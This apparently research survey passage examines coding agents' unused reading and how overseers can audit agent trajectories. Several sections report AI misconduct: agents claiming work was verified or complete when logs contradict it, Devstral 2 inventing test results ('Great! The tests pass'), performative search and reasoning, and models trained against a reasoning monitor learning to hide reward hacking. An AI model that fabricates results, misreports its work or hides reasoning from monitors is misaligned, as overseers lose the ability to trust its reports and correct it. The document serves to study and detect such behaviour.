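*Repeats* are second and later readings of the same code. *CORVUS* (2026) analysed runs of Claude Sonnet 4 and found that 834 of 3,207 file reads, or 26 percent, were duplicates. The agent typically reread a file when the earlier copy was buried in a long context, the file had changed, or it was checking an edit. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) points out that a typical scaffold doesn't warn the model when it is about to reopen a file, so agents have little help in avoiding needless repeats.

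Repeats are more common in runs that go badly. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive runs had many more repeated file views and succeeded less often. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* cites research by Majgaonkar and colleagues in which failed runs were longer than successful ones, even though the agent had identified the file to change in 72 to 81 percent of the failures. The paper attributes the extra length to agents repeating work they had already done. Some of it may also have come from writing and testing fixes that didn't work.

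The drop score is meant to capture needed code that the agent saw and then dropped. In the shop example, an agent might read the table of upper-case codes and then write a fix that converts the customer's input to lower case. The theory doesn't make this unavoidable, because the search has already succeeded. Code can also get lost before the model sees it. *VITAL-RAG* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that select code for a model instead of letting it search. Needed code was among the top five results for 64 percent of tasks, but only 40 percent of tasks still had the complete snippet after the system trimmed the results to fit a 4,096-token limit.

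*Code the agent used but did not declare* looks unused only because researchers measure use by what the agent declares. For example, an agent may leave the shop's `discounts.py` out of its declaration because the file needs no change, even though the call to `clean_code` in that file led the agent to the fault.

None of the published measures separates all five. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, used the ratio of files an agent touched to files in its final change. By that measure, `discounts.py` and the banner file would be equally superfluous. They detected no difference in the ratio between five sets of tasks, but the mix of ruled-out files and repeats could change completely without changing the ratio.

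### Is a missed file worse than a wasted read?

One explanation for all this reading is that it's rational. If missing a necessary file ruins the fix and opening an extra one costs little, an agent should open files that will probably be useless. Let $p$ be the chance that a file makes the difference between failure and success, $L$ the loss from failing, and $c$ the cost of reading the file. The agent should open it if

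$$pL > c$$

Suppose a correct fix scores 1 point and each file read subtracts 0.02. The agent should then open any file with more than a 2 percent chance of turning a failed fix into a correct one. If ten files each have an independent 5 percent chance, all ten are worth opening, even though 60 percent of the time none of them will help. An overseer reviewing one of those runs would see ten wasted reads, although each was worth making given the odds.

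The benchmark results fit this explanation loosely. In *CONTEXTBENCH*, the models with higher recall solved more tasks, and Gemini, with the highest precision, solved the fewest. *CONTEXTBENCH* also tested GPT-5 in five scaffolds, and the one with the lowest line precision, Prometheus at 0.20, solved the most tasks (51.2 percent). But these are comparisons between whole systems, which differ in many ways besides how widely they read.

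Within a single model, the relation can reverse. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that every model usually has a point beyond which opening more files is a sign of trouble. Hard tasks probably cause both the extra reading and the failures, so this doesn't show that the reading did harm.

#### When extra files do harm

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeGrep*, a different team from the one that disguised repositories, argue the reverse about files that a search tool recommends to an agent. They reason that an agent can usually find a missing file on its own, while an irrelevant one takes up space in the context and distracts it. They tested three search tools by adding each tool's suggestions to the prompt of the same agent, OpenHands running on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

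| Search tool | Precision | Recall | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25.8% | 631,000 |
| BM25 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 25.2% | 763,000 |
| Jina | 0.45 | 0.47 | 25.8% | 587,000 |
| CodeGrep | 0.68 | 0.44 | 27.0% | 514,000 |

BM25 matches words, Jina compares meanings, and CodeGrep is a language model trained to search. Chen and colleagues conclude that suggestions clearly help only when their precision exceeds a threshold somewhere between 0.45 and 0.68. CodeGrep found a smaller share of the relevant files than Jina but saved more tokens, which supports their view that precision matters more than recall.

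Their threshold also implies a rough price for a bad suggestion. If a relevant file saves $b$ and an irrelevant one costs $h$, suggestions with precision $q$ break even when

$$qb = (1-q)h$$

A break-even precision of 0.45 means that the harm from an irrelevant file is about 0.8 times the benefit of a relevant one. At 0.68, the harm is about 2.1 times the benefit.

The savings are better established than the threshold. CodeGrep cut token use by 15 percent on the 96 tasks that the agent solved both with and without it. The differences in tasks solved are three to six out of 500. Two earlier versions of CodeGrep also don't fit a simple threshold. The version with a precision of 0.64 saved 0.6 percent of tokens, while the one with a precision of 0.59 saved 7 percent.

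A good suggestion can keep an agent from reading code it won't use. In django-15278, for example, a user reported that adding a certain kind of database field crashed on SQLite. Without suggestions, the agent searched for "oauth2", a word from the user's example that doesn't occur in Django. It looked at 13 files, none of which contained the fault, and stopped after 74 actions without a fix. When CodeGrep suggested three files, including the right one, the agent fixed the bug in 15 actions. In a pilot experiment by Qin and Xie, agents also explored less when they started with files from a search tool than when they started with random irrelevant ones.

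Extra files can do harm when space is fixed. In *The Recall Trap*, Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) gave models 12 snippets of code and no way to read more. Snippets from about 12 different files included a file that needed changing in 87.8 percent of tasks, compared with 80.6 percent for snippets from about five files. Yet gpt-5.6-sol solved 39.2 percent of tasks with the wider selection and 46.8 percent with the narrower one, which included more of each file. When BM25 chose the snippets, the wider selection did better. Adkins and Trapaidze detected no effect in agents that could open files freely.

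*Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) found that irrelevant material also worsened answers to questions about repositories. An extra file therefore does harm beyond using up tokens, but how much depends on whether the model can still get what the file displaced. An agent that is free to keep reading has more reason to open a file that is unlikely to help than the fixed-space results suggest.

#### What the agent needs once it knows where to edit

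Extra reading could also help an agent write the fix, even if it doesn't help find the fault. Sam-Bodden tested this on 70 tasks whose correct fix changes at least two files, giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the fault's location in advance. The model had to write the fix in one go and could not open files or run tests.

The model solved 19 tasks when given each full file, an average of 25,426 tokens. It solved 25 when given only the functions and other code that the correct fix changes, an average of 6,876 tokens. It solved 23 when also given outlines of the remaining code, which raised the average to 8,629 tokens. These differences could be due to chance, and the shorter versions had an advantage because they showed the model which parts to edit. Still, the model did at least as well with about a quarter of the text.

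*TraceLite* found something similar in an agent with tools. The agent solved 78 of 100 tasks when it was given the code location that an earlier search had found, but not the record of that search. This was about as many as it solved with the full record, and it used 30 percent fewer input tokens.

These results suggest that much of what an agent reads is useful only for finding the place to edit. But somebody had to supply that location. An agent that must find it alone still has to open files, though it could safely discard many of them afterwards.

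Researchers have tested how extra code affects results, but not whether agents weigh the risk of missing a file against the effort of reading one they don't need. Agents may read widely because the benefit justifies the effort, or out of habit. The agent in *Calibrate-Then-Act* that always checked a file's format first, whatever the penalties, is a reason to suspect habit. Reading widely also doesn't reliably turn up the right code, since the agents that Qin and Xie logged often missed every needed file.

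### How much comes from the tools?

If an agent needs a 20-line function and opens the whole 300-line file, it has 280 unused lines in its context, even though it chose the right file. *SWE-Pruner* attributes much of the waste in agents' contexts to commands that return entire files or large blocks.

*CODESTRUCT* (2026) tested the effect of tools by removing one that lets an agent read code by its structure, for example one function at a time. Of 500 tasks, Qwen3-32B then failed 60 that it had solved with the tool. On those 60, its average token use rose from 260,000 to 870,000 as it turned to repeated full-file reads, text searches and trial and error. GPT-5-mini failed 54 tasks that it had solved with the tool and used 64 percent more tokens on them. These are the tasks where losing the tool hurt most, so the average effect over all tasks is probably smaller.

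Tools are only part of the explanation. The four models in *CONTEXTBENCH* all used the same shell commands, yet GPT-5 retrieved about ten times as many lines per reading step as Devstral 2. Those commands can print any number of lines, so the difference must come from how much each model requests.

### Do instructions cause the exploring?

Many projects include a file of instructions for coding agents, often called `AGENTS.md`, which may describe the project's layout and specify which tests to run. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents with and without such files. The agents attempted 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written their own instructions.

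The agents searched more, read more files and ran more tests when they had instruction files. Files written by a language model raised the average cost by 20 percent on the first set and 23 percent on the second, without significantly changing the share of tasks solved. Files written by developers raised costs by up to 19 percent, and their benefit of 2.4 percentage points could be due to chance.

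The overviews in these files didn't help agents find the right place. Agents took about as many steps with an overview as without one to reach a file that the correct fix changed, and GPT-5.1 mini took significantly more. It ran several commands to find the instruction file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the scaffold had already put the text in its context.

Agents followed specific instructions. They used the Python tool `uv` 1.6 times per task on average when the instruction file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. So instructions can cause reading that doesn't improve the result, but they account for only a small part of the total. On the well-known projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 54.4 steps per task without an instruction file and 57.2 with one, while GPT-5.2 took 12.5 and 12.7. The scaffolds' built-in instructions may also encourage exploration, but this experiment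 didn't vary them.

A smaller study didn't find the increase. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three conditions over 288 runs: no instructions, the full file in the prompt, and a set of topic pages that the agent could consult. Codex, running GPT-5.5, averaged 32 tool calls in every condition. Claude Code's number of calls didn't change significantly either. The study used only 17 tasks from three projects, so it could have missed a modest effect.

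In one of those projects, instructions appeared to reduce unnecessary work. The instruction file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without instructions, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt and 1.67 times with topic pages. The comparison rests on four tasks, so it's only suggestive, but it fits Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that agents follow the instructions in these files. Agents should therefore read more when told to explore, and run time-consuming steps less often when warned about them.

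### What training rewards

If a model's training rewards it only for passing tests, it gets the same reward for a fix whether it opened five files or 50. The model then has no direct incentive to read less, and it has a strong incentive to read more if extra reading occasionally turns a failing fix into a passing one.

Experiments with web search agents show that training can change this. *SlimSearcher* (2026) trained a model on successful searches that were also efficient. Compared with training on any successful search, this raised accuracy on GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, from 64.1 to 66.5 percent and reduced tool use from 25.9 rounds to 24.5. A later training stage rewarded efficiency, but only if the answer was correct. Without that condition, the model almost stopped searching and its accuracy fell to 13.6 percent. *CRISP* (2026) also trained web agents to make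 fewer redundant calls, and they remained more selective when further training rewarded only results.

Training can also encourage exploration. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes giving extra weight to training examples that showed exploration. Without the extra weight, the average number of distinct code locations fell from 1.98 to 1.74 on SWE-bench Verified, and the share of tasks solved fell from 35.2 to 34.8 percent. On a second benchmark, the number of locations fell from 4.13 to 3.70 and the success rate from 24.2 to 23.2 percent. If these small drops in success rate are real, some of the exploration was useful.

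Rewarding efficiency can also go wrong in less obvious ways. The first version of CodeGrep lost reward for averaging more than four tool calls per turn, yet it needed 3.8 turns per search, compared with 2.3 for the final version. For the final version, the researchers moved the efficiency adjustment to a different part of the training calculation and stopped scoring the model on exact line ranges.

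Together with the shortened training runs in *JET*, these experiments show that training affects how much an agent searches. It's unclear why GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 read as much as they did, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the rewards they used in training in enough detail.

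## What can an overseer learn from the record of an agent's search?

A coding agent's trajectory usually shows that it read plenty of material it never used. There are five kinds of unused reading, and some are unavoidable, so an overseer can't treat unused reading by itself as a sign of either diligence or wrongdoing.

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) measured how little such reading reveals. It analysed 1,815 runs in which the OpenHands scaffold, using one of eight models, attempted 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, it merged several passing runs into a diagram of routes known to work, then checked whether other runs inspected files off those routes. Failing runs were 1.58 times as likely as passing runs to do so.

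Of the 1,815 runs, 679 failed, so the chance of failure before reading any record is 37 percent. Finding an off-route file multiplies the odds of failure, 679 to 1,136, by 1.58, which raises the chance to 49 percent. The overseer should still think success slightly more likely than failure.

The length of the record is also a poor guide to whether a run succeeded. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, found that three agents' failed runs were 12.6 to 82.5 percent longer on average than their successful ones. But agents fail more often on hard tasks, and hard tasks take longer. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, held the task fixed by comparing 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were longer, at 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

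Reaching the right file also does not show that the fix is right. In most of the failed runs that Majgaonkar and colleagues studied, the agent had edited every file in the correct fix. The share was lowest on SWE-bench Verified, at 59 to 67 percent. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that all 19 agents failed, though each needed only a small change to one file. The best agent found the right file every time. In one task, the plotting library matplotlib had a bug that doubled a figure's resolution on some screens and then saved the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again after each reload. The agent identified the cause, but it edited four other files to prevent the doubling, when the correct fix was to save the original value.

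### Signs worth following up

A sign is useful if it appears at very different rates in good and bad runs. One candidate is a strong lead that the agent never follows. In the Django case, the agent reproduced the bug in SQLite but still ignored the `sqlite3/` folder.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,794 runs of command-line tasks by seven models in three scaffolds. Two people checked the labels on every failed run. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but before recovery became impossible, the agent responded to at least one in 92 percent of successful runs and 37 percent of failed runs.

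The true ratio is probably smaller, because the annotators knew how each run had ended and because agents had less time to respond in failed runs. The count stopped once recovery was impossible, which happened by about step 12 in half of the failed runs.

An overseer should also check decisions the agent made before it opened the relevant file. Zhao and colleagues traced each failure to the error that decided it. The median decisive error came at step 7, while the median failed run lasted 27 steps. The most common cause, at 30.7 percent, was acting on an unverified assumption. In one run, the agent tried to create a folder with `sudo`, a program that grants administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". The program wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and set up the folder in the wrong place.

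An early decision can still be correct, since the model may remember the project. In that case the trajectory contains no evidence for the decision, and the overseer has to check it against the code. Across the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção compared, those that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (correlation 0.68), but the agents they examined more closely each waited about as long on simple tasks as on complex ones. An early edit may therefore be better evidence of which agent is running than of whether the edit is sound.

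Memory is also one explanation when an agent opens a file that no cue led to. In the online shop, nothing in the bug report points to `text_utils.py`, so an agent that opened it first would need some other source of scent. An overseer can check whether the file's name or any of its functions appeared in anything the agent had received by then. If none did, the lead may have come from training, from a common convention such as keeping tests in a `tests` folder, or from a sub-agent whose search is missing from the log. If it came from training, the run is weak evidence that the agent can navigate unfamiliar code. This sign is based on the theory, not on counts of real runs.

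The easiest sign to check is a claim with no matching read or test. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) looked for runs in which the agent said its work was verified but had run no relevant check after its last edit. It found 22 in one set of 510 runs and 32 in another, or 4 to 6 percent, although an AI assistant did the reviewing. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, the record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. An overseer with limited time should therefore check claims of success first.

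### A constructed trajectory

The trajectory below is constructed. It returns to the shop whose checkout rejects lower-case discount codes, with one addition: a file for gift cards.

| Step | Cue | What the agent learned | What an overseer may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches for "discount" | The word in the bug report | Hits in `discounts.py`, `banner.py`, `test_discounts.py` and the translation files | A normal start |
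| 2. Opens `banner.py` | A hit on the line "Enter your discount code" | The file only displays an advertisement | An innocent detour, since a real cue led there |
| 3. Opens `discounts.py` | The file name and a hit | It passes the customer's input through `clean_code`, then looks it up in a table of upper-case codes | The agent has a strong lead |
| 4. Searches for `clean_code` | The call in `discounts.py` | `text_utils.py` defines it, and `gift_cards.py` also calls it | The agent followed the lead and turned up another |
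| 5. Opens `text_utils.py` | The definition in the search results | The function strips spaces but keeps lower-case letters | What the agent has read supports the diagnosis |
| 6. Edits `clean_code` to convert input to capitals | The mismatch between the function and the table | The edit went through | The agent chose a fix that affects gift cards before opening `gift_cards.py` |
| 7. Adds a lower-case code to `test_discounts.py` and runs it | The test file found in step 1 | The tests pass | Good evidence about discount codes, none about gift cards |
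| 8. Reports that lower-case discount codes work and that gift cards are unaffected | None for the second claim | Nothing new | The first claim has support, and the second has no matching read or test |

The agent opened `banner.py` and `discounts.py` without changing them, but neither is a reason for concern. The problem is in a file that the agent never opened, so counting the files it read but didn't use wouldn't reveal the problem.

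Gift cards may still work. The overseer can conclude only that nothing the agent did in this record could have established the claim that they do, not that the claim is false or that the agent meant to mislead. Opening `gift_cards.py` would show whether gift-card codes contain lower-case letters. If they do, the edit breaks them. The overseer can find that file's name in the trajectory, while a reviewer who saw only the changed line in `text_utils.py` would have had to think of searching for other callers.

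### Passing runs with a weak process

Tests can also pass after a search that gives little reason for confidence. Sahoo and colleagues scored every run on how closely it followed the known routes and how sensibly it moved between exploring, editing and checking. They classified 122 of the 1,136 passing runs, or 10.7 percent, as "Lucky Passes". In 42 of these, the agent made repeated, poorly organised attempts until one worked. In 41, it made a partial fix that passed because the tests didn't cover the rest. Another 19 were short runs with no checking. Only five were classified as lucky because of excessive exploration, which is further evidence that wide reading doesn't reliably indicate a problem.

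The 10.7 percent figure depends on the researchers' cut-off, which they took from a smaller, separate set of runs. It also includes 15 runs that reached a valid solution by an unusual route, and without them it would be 9.4 percent. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent of passing runs for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2 percent for GPT-4.1.

The score is only a moderately good test of whether a fix works. Given one passing and one failing run, a related version of the score ranked the passing run higher about 77 percent of the time. The method also needs at least five passing runs of the same task, which an overseer of new work doesn't have. The overseer can still look for repeated edits with no new reading between them, and for edits that no test covers.

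### The overseer is a forager too

In foraging terms, the prey for someone reviewing an agent's work is a fault in the finished change. The patches are the messages, tool results and source files where evidence of a fault might be, and each takes time to read. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 changes that GitHub's coding agent proposed to public projects. In 58 percent of them, nobody commented to ask the agent for more work, though some developers may have read the change and had nothing to ask.

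A trajectory gives a reviewer far more to read than a diff, which lists the lines that a change adds and removes. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the extra material helps AI reviewers. Three coding agents each attempted 113 tasks, producing 339 implementations. GPT-5.6 Sol compared these with reference solutions that the agents and reviewers never saw, and wrote 882 comments describing problems. When the researchers tried the same procedure on 100 changes that people had reviewed, it recovered 81 percent of the human reviewers' comments on average.

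GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed each implementation through two review tools, giving six combinations of coding agent and tool. Every reviewer could inspect the final change and the repository. The table shows how many of the known problems the reviewers found, averaged over the six combinations, and the range of median costs.

| What the reviewer also received | Known problems found | Cost per review |
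|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% | $0.36–0.56 |
| The full trajectory | 25.9% | not reported |
| The full trajectory, after first inspecting the code | 27.1% | $0.71–1.06 |
| The full trajectory, with instructions to pick out useful evidence first | 27.8% | $0.60–0.91 |
| Only the user's and agent's messages | 29.0% | $0.45–0.60 |
| An evidence-linked map | 30.4% | $1.13–2.06 |

To make the map, the reviewer read the trajectory before looking at the code and wrote a list of questions, usually eight. For each question, the reviewer cited the events that prompted it and named a place in the code, a case that might fail and a way to check it.

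The results fit information foraging theory. Reviewers with the full trajectory retrieved only about 10 percent of its text, so they were choosing what to read, and the raw log had few cues to guide them. Reviewers found more with just the messages, without any tool calls or tool results, than with the full trajectory. This is the study's best evidence that better cues help more than additional text. The map's advantage is harder to interpret. Reviewers who used it processed 2.8 to 6.2 times as many input tokens as those who saw only the change, so some of the gain may come from the extra work.

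An agent's messages are good cues for where to look for faults because they show what it assumed. In one task, an agent had to extend cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into typed objects and lets developers register their own conversion functions. The agent wrote that its new code would still use those functions. The reviewer tested this by registering a function that always returned 999. The new code returned 1, so it had bypassed the function.

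Whether the map is worth its price depends on how serious a missed fault would be. The map helped most on GPT-5.5's code in GitHub's review tool, where it raised the number of problems found from 95 to 136. The messages alone raised it to 133. If each of the 113 reviews cost the median amount, each additional problem found cost about $3.60 with the map and $0.24 with the messages. The map did much better than the messages on 51 problems that explained why an implementation failed its task. Reviewers found 40.4 percent of these with the map, 30.8 percent with the messages and 22.9 percent with the change alone.

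Full trajectories did not help reviewers find problems in code by GPT-5.6 Sol. The number found fell from 30 to 28 of 185 with one review tool and from 31 to 30 with the other. These drops could be chance, but even the map added only five problems with the first tool and three with the second. This code had the fewest known problems, and reviewers without a trajectory found a smaller share of them than in the other agents' code. Its problems may therefore have been harder to spot.

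Good cues can also draw a reviewer away from other problems. On GPT-5.5's code in the other review tool, reviewers with the map found 58 problems that reviewers without it missed, but they missed 28 that the others found. Luo and colleagues also didn't measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong, so a method that finds more problems might also waste more of a developer's time on wrong comments.

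One flaw in the comparison is that reviewers who saw only the change never received the task description, while the others got it as part of the trajectory. Knowing the task probably accounts for some of the gain over the change alone, though it can't explain why messages beat full trajectories. Zhao and colleagues showed how much this knowledge can matter by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of a run and judge whether it was already beyond recovery. Given only the task's name, the model caught 18.2 percent of the unrecoverable runs, compared with 28.8 percent when it was also given the main requirements. For failures caused by ignoring a requirement, the share rose from 3 to 22 percent.

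### Checking a claim against its source

Reviewers can make their own unsupported claims about a trajectory. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a system to prevent this. One model investigates a run through short queries, each of which returns a small part of the record or of the files the agent left behind. It must submit each claim with the exact location of its source before relying on it. The system then tries to retrieve the source and rejects the claim if it can't. Otherwise, it compares exact values mechanically and passes anything that needs interpretation to a second model, which is given only the claim and the cited text.

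In the paper's main example, an assistant had to update a household spending report and replied that it had done so. The saved report listed $1,147 in Amazon purchases, but the account data the assistant had retrieved showed $1,832.48. An overseer would have to compare the report with the trajectory to see the error.

The researchers also planted faults in 637 runs and paired each with a clean version. Their system detected 97 percent of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2 percent of the clean runs. Another AI verifier, Gandalf, detected 74 percent with 7 percent false alarms when it had the full record. In a separate test, the system's F1 score, which reflects both missed and false findings and has a maximum of 1, fell by 0.15 when it had access to only the final state. Loading the whole record into its context raised the score by 0.01 and tripled the cost. As in the code review study,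 access to the record helped, but loading all of it at once added little.

Most of this evidence comes from personal-assistant tasks. The only coding test used 31 runs from SWE-bench Lite in which human annotators had marked the errors. The system located 43 percent of the errors, compared with 24 percent for Gandalf, but correctly identified both the location and the type of error in only 10 percent of cases. The same discipline would immediately expose the claim about gift cards in the constructed trajectory, because no location in the record could support it.

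### What the log leaves out

All these methods use a record of what the model received and produced. The record shows that the text of `discounts.py` was in the context when the model edited `clean_code`, but not that the text affected the edit. A model that remembered a similar bug could have opened the same files in the same order and made the same change. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) compares the trajectories of failed and successful runs and can locate where they diverge, but it doesn't explain why a particular run failed.

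The agent's stated reasons don't fill this gap. Even what programmers said while thinking aloud only weakly predicted where they went next, and the agent in the cattrs task described a design that its code didn't follow. Training can make the problem worse. Sanayei and colleagues cite research in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide evidence of reward hacking, which is earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

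The agent's stated reasons are still useful as leads, because an overseer can test an assumption whether or not the agent relied on it. To find out whether the agent relied on a file, the overseer has to alter the file and run the agent again.

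## How can real investigation be told apart from performative search?

Search is performative if nothing it could have found would have changed what the agent did. In symbols, suppose a search could return any finding in a set $O$. Given everything the agent had before the search, the search is performative if

$$P(a \mid o) = P(a \mid o') \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and all } o, o' \in O$$

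Anyone who calls a search performative should specify the set of findings $O$ they have in mind, because almost any agent would change course if a search revealed that the repository was empty. A sensible choice is the findings that someone who hadn't looked yet would consider possible. A search can also be more or less performative, since a finding might lower the chance of an edit only from 90 percent to 85.

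In the online shop, suppose the agent plans to make `clean_code` convert input to capitals, and gift cards use the same function:

| What the agent does | Could a finding have changed the fix? | Kind of search |
|---|---|---|
| Opens `banner.py` and finds only an advertisement | Yes, if the file had handled discount codes | Real, though wasted in hindsight |
| Opens `gift_cards.py`, finds upper-case codes and keeps its plan | Yes, lower-case codes would have ruled the plan out | Real |
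| Does the same, but would have kept its plan whatever the file contained | No | Performative |

The two visits to `gift_cards.py` leave identical trajectories, so measures of unused context can't tell them apart. An agent could search performatively even while opening only files that experts had marked as necessary.

An agent can search performatively without meaning to deceive anyone. It might search only because the runs it learned from in training always included a search. An agent that does mean to deceive might really investigate, for example by reading the tests to find which cases they don't cover.

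### How a search can have no effect

#### The agent already has its answer

A model that memorised a project in training may know the fix before it opens a file. The best evidence on answers held in advance comes from a study of reasoning, not code search. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, gave multiple-choice questions to two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They used three methods to predict the final answer from part of the reasoning:

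- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, predicted the answer from the activations so far.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning short and made the model choose immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had reached an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer accurately from the beginning, but the monitor couldn't do so until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and generally improved together.

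Boppana and colleagues measured performative reasoning as the difference between the rates at which the monitor's and the probe's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, the difference fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so some of its reasoning on the harder questions was apparently performative too.

Some of the visible deliberation was real. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also detected a large shift in the model's confidence. The results were inconsistent on whether they happened at the same moment as the shift.

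Unlike reasoning, searching gives the model text it didn't have before, so a fix that a probe could predict before a search might still change if the search found something unexpected. Early prediction is a reason to suspect performative search, but not proof of it. A simple version of this test for coding agents would be to ask for a fix in a throwaway copy of the conversation before the agent opens a file. If the early fix matches the final one, the agent may not have needed the file. By analogy with the two sets of questions, matches should be most common on easy bugs in well-known projects.

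#### The agent invents its findings

The study that compared agents' reading with gold contexts includes an extreme example from Devstral 2. The model had to fix a Django function, `call_command`, which failed when a caller supplied one of a required set of mutually exclusive options. It produced a single reply of nearly 14,000 tokens, which contained a claim to have found the issue, a script to reproduce the bug, requests for test runs and the statement "Great! The tests pass."

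The scaffold accepts exactly one command per reply. This reply contained 107, and the scaffold rejected it without running any of them, so the model had invented every result in it. In its next message, the model wrote that it had implemented the fix and tested it thoroughly, and then submitted its work.

The researchers suggest that this may happen because the model saw these tasks in training or learned a different format for exchanging commands and results. Neither cause involves an intention to deceive. An overseer can detect invented findings from the log alone, because a real result has a matching tool output.

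#### The agent doesn't use what it finds

An agent can also find decisive evidence and fail to act on it. One agent described earlier reproduced a Django bug in SQLite and then fixed only the MySQL code. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure in simulated organisms, where they could calculate the result of every possible experiment.

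Each organism had 20 invented genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block genes and observe three traits, and then had to name the fault and propose a treatment. Seven language models took part. In 91 percent of the sessions where experiments could separate the true fault from other possible faults, the agent ran at least one such experiment before naming a fault. It named the right one in only 30 percent of those sessions.

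In one session, the agent tested the gene it suspected in three ways, and each result pointed to the true fault instead. It ran 14 more experiments and still blamed the suspected gene. The agent's treatment worked, so a reviewer who checked only the outcome would have seen a success.

Gogleva and colleagues traced much of the problem to the models' inability to predict what results each candidate fault would produce. When given those predictions and the full record of a session, the models identified the fault that the evidence supported 88 to 100 percent of the time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, accuracy fell to between 51 and 74 percent. An agent that can't tell what a finding implies leaves much the same record as one that would disregard it, but better explanations might help only the first.

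Agents that both raised and lowered the activity of the true cause diagnosed it correctly 71 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for agents that tested it in only one direction. This doesn't prove that two-way testing helps, because the first group may have tested the cause more thoroughly because they already suspected it. The nearest equivalent in code is to run a failing test with the fix, then remove the fix and run the test again, which an overseer could look for in a log.

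### Did the agent inspect the evidence?

The weakest test is whether the agent looked at the evidence its answer needed. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) applied this test to agents that diagnose faults in databases. In its main example, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million when the correct figure is $127 million, because the exchange rates are a day out of date. The exchange-rate table feeds a payments table, which feeds a revenue table, which feeds the dashboard.

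Kwok and colleagues planted each fault, so they knew the cause and the path from it to the symptom. They counted a correct diagnosis as supported if the agent had inspected at least half of that path:

$$\frac{|V \cap \pi|}{|\pi|} \geq \frac{1}{2}$$

$V$ is the set of objects the agent inspected, and $\pi$ is the set of objects on the path, which here are the three tables. An agent passes if it opens the exchange rates and the payments table and traces the links. It fails if it reads only the dashboard figure and a build log, even if it then correctly guesses the exchange rates.

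Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, correctly diagnosed an average of 48 percent of faults. On average, 18 percent of a model's correct diagnoses were unsupported. Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model, the figure was 15 percent.

Many of these unsupported answers probably weren't blind guesses. All 75 came from cases with an explicit failure, such as a build error, which can reveal the faulty column. In the cases without an explicit failure, all 105 correct diagnoses were supported.

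In another experiment, the researchers tested the role of the error text directly by hiding the logs from GPT-5 mini and replacing the problem description with a general category. Unsupported correct answers fell from 15 percent of runs to none, and correct answers overall fell from 35 percent to 10 percent. The agent had evidently been relying on the text, and reading an answer off an error message is real investigation, even if it is short.

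A more basic weakness is that coverage measures where the agent looked, not whether what it saw affected its answer. An agent that chose its answer first and then opened all three tables would pass. Training that rewards coverage could encourage this. When Kwok and colleagues rewarded a model for coverage as well as correctness, the supported share of its correct diagnoses rose from 83.7 to 94.6 percent. Accuracy also rose, from 29.2 to 36.7 percent, so the extra inspection probably wasn't just for show. Still, coverage is weaker evidence of real investigation when the agent was trained with a reward for it.

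### What if the evidence is missing or different?

A stronger test is to change the evidence and see whether the agent acts differently. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this with SafeActBench, a benchmark for agents that take actions such as issuing refunds. Before refunding a duplicate charge, an agent must confirm that the charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and that the amount is right.

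The researchers took 43 cases that called for a single action and made one decisive record unavailable. They tested agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash. Without the record, the agents acted less often, by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in 46.5 to 53.5 percent of runs.

In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent had queried the tool that should have supplied the record, so a reviewer who checked the log for a query would have found one. Lin and colleagues note that the query alone doesn't establish that the agent noticed the missing record before it acted.

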